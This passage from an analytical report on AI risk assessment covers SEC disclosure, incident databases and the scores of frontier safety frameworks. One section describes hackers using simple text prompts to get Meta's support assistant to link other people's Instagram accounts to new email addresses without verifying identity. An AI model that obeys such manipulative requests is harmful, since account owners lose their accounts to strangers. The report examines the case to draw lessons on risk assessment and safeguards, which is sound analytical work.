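As a test of foresight, the study is too harsh on any company that assessed a misuse thoroughly but left it out of its filings because the likely cost was too small to interest investors. It is also too lenient, because it counts very vague warnings as disclosure. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot made things up, for example, the matching passage in the company's filing was "AI algorithms may be flawed." In a check of 94 incidents whose risk the company involved had disclosed, one of the two AI coders classed 43 of the matching passages as this general.

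Disclosure has become much more common. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies' own incidents don't seem to have prompted this. Companies began to disclose a type of risk on 972 occasions, and only 6% of those disclosures followed an incident of that type at the same company in the previous year. Most of the change came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and over a quarter of it came in the first three months of 2024, when companies were writing their annual reports.

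### How much of the harm was misuse?

Allmendinger and colleagues also had the model record whether each harm came from intended use or misuse. The model first recorded what the provider presented as the system's purpose, then classified the use that led to the harm. An error by a system doing its normal job counted as intended use. If somebody used a working system to cause harm, that counted as misuse, and the model recorded whether a deployer, a user or an outsider was responsible. It could choose "unclear" only if the reports did not show how anyone had used the system. The researchers instructed it not to assess whether the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, because that is a legal question.

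The researchers released these labels with their data, but their paper doesn't include totals for them. The nearest figure is for a group of risk types called "malicious actors and misuse", which makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 that they could compare with filings. The share is lower mainly because nobody had identified a company behind the system in 1,706 of the group's 3,828 incidents. The comparison therefore leaves out most deliberate misuse.

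The 43% figure is also not the share of incidents that involved misuse. The misuse category covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. A driver who trusts a steering aid too much belongs under human-computer interaction, and hackers who trick a chatbot belong under security. Counting the misuse labels in the released data could give a better figure.

### What incident databases leave out

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that two of the main databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, take their incidents from news articles. Developers could collect much fuller records of their own systems, but they have little incentive to share them. The AI Incident Database's organisers originally hoped that companies and governments would pool their data, but they acknowledge that after eight years this has not happened as they intended.

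News coverage favours large companies, English-speaking countries and dramatic events. A newspaper will probably report a fake video of a politician, but not a clinic receptionist who relies too much on a triage tool. In an automatic classification of 988 incidents published by the AI Incident Database, 283 involve malicious actors and at most 40 involve human-computer interaction, the category that includes over-reliance. Honest mistakes are surely more common than that, but newspapers hardly ever hear about people who misjudge their own symptoms with a chatbot's help.

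The databases also define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, whereas the OECD has a separate category, hazards, for events that could plausibly have led to harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that under-reporting is so widespread that even a database that overcounts some incidents gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. That seems right for totals, but it doesn't make comparisons between kinds of harm reliable. Suppose there are 1,000 deepfakes and 100,000 honest mistakes, and reporters cover one deepfake in ten but only one mistake in 10,000. The database will contain 100 deepfakes and ten mistakes.

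The databases also don't count how often people use AI without harm. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. If incidents double while use quadruples, each use has become half as risky, but a database shows only the doubling.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that use is growing substantially faster than incidents. The comparison rests on three annual data points, and its incident index mixes actual harms with lawsuits and banned accounts, which can rise simply because detection improves. Even if each use is becoming safer, the total harm to victims can still grow as use increases.

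### What researchers write about

An assessor might instead start from the published literature. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of a collection at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gathered 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The documents presented 35% of the risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and the rest were unclear or lacked enough detail to classify.

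These percentages describe what authors discuss rather than what happens. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the collection grew from about 770 categories of risk in August 2024 to over 1,700 in December 2025 because researchers kept adding documents. The increase does not mean that AI became twice as dangerous. Slattery and colleagues also say that they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are.

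"Intentional" is also broad here, covering any risk that someone expects to result from pursuing a goal, such as an employer knowingly using a biased hiring tool for its intended purpose. "Unintentional" includes ordinary product failures in which nobody misused anything. A breakdown by subject is more informative about deliberate and accidental misuse. In the April 2025 version of the collection, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues describe in their preprint *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), malicious actors and misuse account for 16% of the risks, and over-reliance and unsafe use for 4%.

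Reported incidents don't clearly show how common intentional harm is. The MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker, which is based on the AI Incident Database, tags about half of the incidents as intentional, while the database's own page shows 416 out of 988, or 42%. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classifies 133 incidents from the same database and finds that the most common failures were unreliable outputs and bias. It criticises academics for concentrating too much on attacks, yet it also describes misuse as the most common threat for generative AI. Estimates of how common intentional harm is therefore depend heavily on which systems and years a researcher includes.

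The practical danger for a team assessing its own product is copying the literature's priorities into its checklist. A checklist with four entries on malicious users for every one on over-reliance could suit a voice cloner but be badly wrong for a medical chatbot.

### The assistant that gave away Instagram accounts

Meta introduced an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram to automate customer service, including account recovery. From 17 April 2026, hackers used simple text prompts to persuade it to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses, which let them reset the passwords. According to the records collected by Allmendinger and colleagues, the hijacked accounts included those of ordinary users and the retailer Sephora, as well as the former Obama White House account. The hackers posted pro-Iranian messages on some accounts and offered others for sale.

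Meta had described both parts of this danger 11 weeks earlier, in its annual report of 29 January. It warned that outsiders might trick employees, contractors, vendors or users into giving them access to data, and it also mentioned "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". Fraudsters have long phoned help desks pretending to be locked-out customers, so an assistant that could change an account's email address was an obvious target.

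The study compared only Meta's filings, so it does not show whether the company had assessed the assistant internally, or what it concluded. A written misuse case would still have been useful, because the theft depended on two conditions: the assistant could change an email address, and it did so without verifying who was asking. Meta could have removed the second condition by requiring a code sent to the old address. Customers who had lost access to their old email, who are among those most in need of help, would then have recovered their accounts more slowly and might have had to wait for a human.

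Meta published its next quarterly report thirteen days after the attacks began. It added "AI agents" to its list of targets that outsiders might trick, and changed "may introduce" to "have introduced" when describing new vulnerabilities from its AI work. It did not acknowledge the attacks. The new wording looks like a response to them, but Meta may have drafted it before it knew about them.

Allmendinger and colleagues count this incident among those whose risk the company disclosed both before and after it happened. By that measure it is one of the better results, but the hackers still got the accounts. Warning investors does not protect users unless the company also changes the product.

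### How the safety frameworks scored

Frontier developers set out their capability thresholds in published safety frameworks. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, graded 12 of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise earned more than a phrase such as "we may consider". The last column below shows what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks.

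| Area | Median | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and deciding how much is acceptable | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8%. A typical company could triple its score just by copying its competitors, so unrealistic standards aren't the only reason for the low scores.

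Two of the frameworks' weakest areas are directly relevant to misuse. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover risks outside the categories it had already chosen, so the frameworks offer little protection against a misuse that nobody has listed. Every company also scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

The scores reflect what companies promise, which may be better or worse than what they do. xAI had one of the higher scores for modelling how harm might happen and had committed to sharing test results, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card. xAI's draft framework had set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds.

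Rankings also depend on the grader. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave them 5% and 20%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, the technology company that came third. Some grades are out of date, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that SaferAI had assessed. The researchers assume that a better framework means less risk, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

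### The main objections to assessment

Critics object that developers judge their own products, and xAI's missing model card shows that a promise can mean little when nobody enforces it. The usual reply is that outside auditors could check the work. Companies often answer that their secrets are too sensitive to share, but Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and hired hackers under strict terms. Because a company may pick a lenient auditor, Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These are good proposals, but most of the auditing system they require does not exist yet, so the objection largely stands for now.

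A second worry is that paperwork replaces safety. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, said disclosure mandates "can backfire" and may not produce much useful information. He was discussing a proposed federal database of AI incidents in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, and favoured a narrower focus on critical incidents. The SEC filings give his concern some support. Companies kept disclosing the relevant risk after 845 incidents. In 45% of these cases they left the passage about it unchanged, and in another 44% they changed the wording without adding anything about the risk.

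Defenders can reply that a written assessment at least gives other people something to check. Without Meta's filing, outsiders would not know that the company had foreseen the danger. Some assessments also lead to changes in a project, as officials in Australia's trial reported. An organisation could guard against empty paperwork by recording on the first page of each assessment what changed in the product as a result. If that space stays blank for years, either the products are already very safe or the assessments are a waste of money.

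Screening can also miss small harms that add up. If a hypothetical company had 500 AI products, each expected to cause $20,000 of harm a year, every product could fall below its cut-off for a formal assessment, even though together they would cause $10 million of harm a year. A cut-off that rises with the company's size makes this worse. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in such a large company.

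The argument for a cut-off is that some products will always fall below it and that assessing everything costs too much. If a formal assessment costs $15,000 and has a 30% chance of halving the harm, assessing all 500 products would cost $7.5 million and save $1.5 million a year. That is a fair reason to screen each product, but not to ignore their combined harm. The company could group its products by the kind of harm and carry out one assessment of, say, staff relying too much on automatic summaries. If 200 of the products have that problem, the same fix may work in most of them.

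### The nearest evidence that assessment works

To find out whether formal assessments prevent harm, researchers would have to compare similar systems released with and without them. Neither the incident study nor the grading of frameworks makes this comparison. The closest evidence is about public disclosure, mostly in other industries. Allmendinger and colleagues summarise several examples.

Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to report their safety records in financial filings. AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. In cybersecurity, however, companies' warnings about security risks became less informative after the SEC issued guidance in 2011. The warnings had given some indication of which companies would later suffer breaches, but after the guidance, companies began to disclose such risks whether or not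 they were particularly exposed.

The difference may come from what companies had to publish. Mining companies report injuries that have already happened, which are hard to play down, whereas cybersecurity warnings are general statements about the future. Most AI risk assessments are more like the warnings. Companies would probably face more pressure if they also published outcomes, such as how many users followed wrong advice or how many accounts an assistant gave to strangers, than if they listed more possible harms.

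Outside pressure has changed AI products. The self-driving car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition in 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to regulators, courts and the press rather than to disclosure.

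Researchers could test assessments more directly. Canada's scoring system imposes stricter requirements on a system that scores 51% than on one that scores 49%, although the two may be almost equally risky. Researchers could compare complaints and corrected decisions on either side of that line. They would need many more systems than one government is likely to have, and they would have to check whether departments had adjusted their answers to stay below the line. A large company could run a better-controlled experiment by randomly choosing some of its low-risk products for a full assessment and counting the problems in both groups over the next two years. It could not ethically do the same with products that might kill someone, so the evidence would remain weakest for the most dangerous systems.
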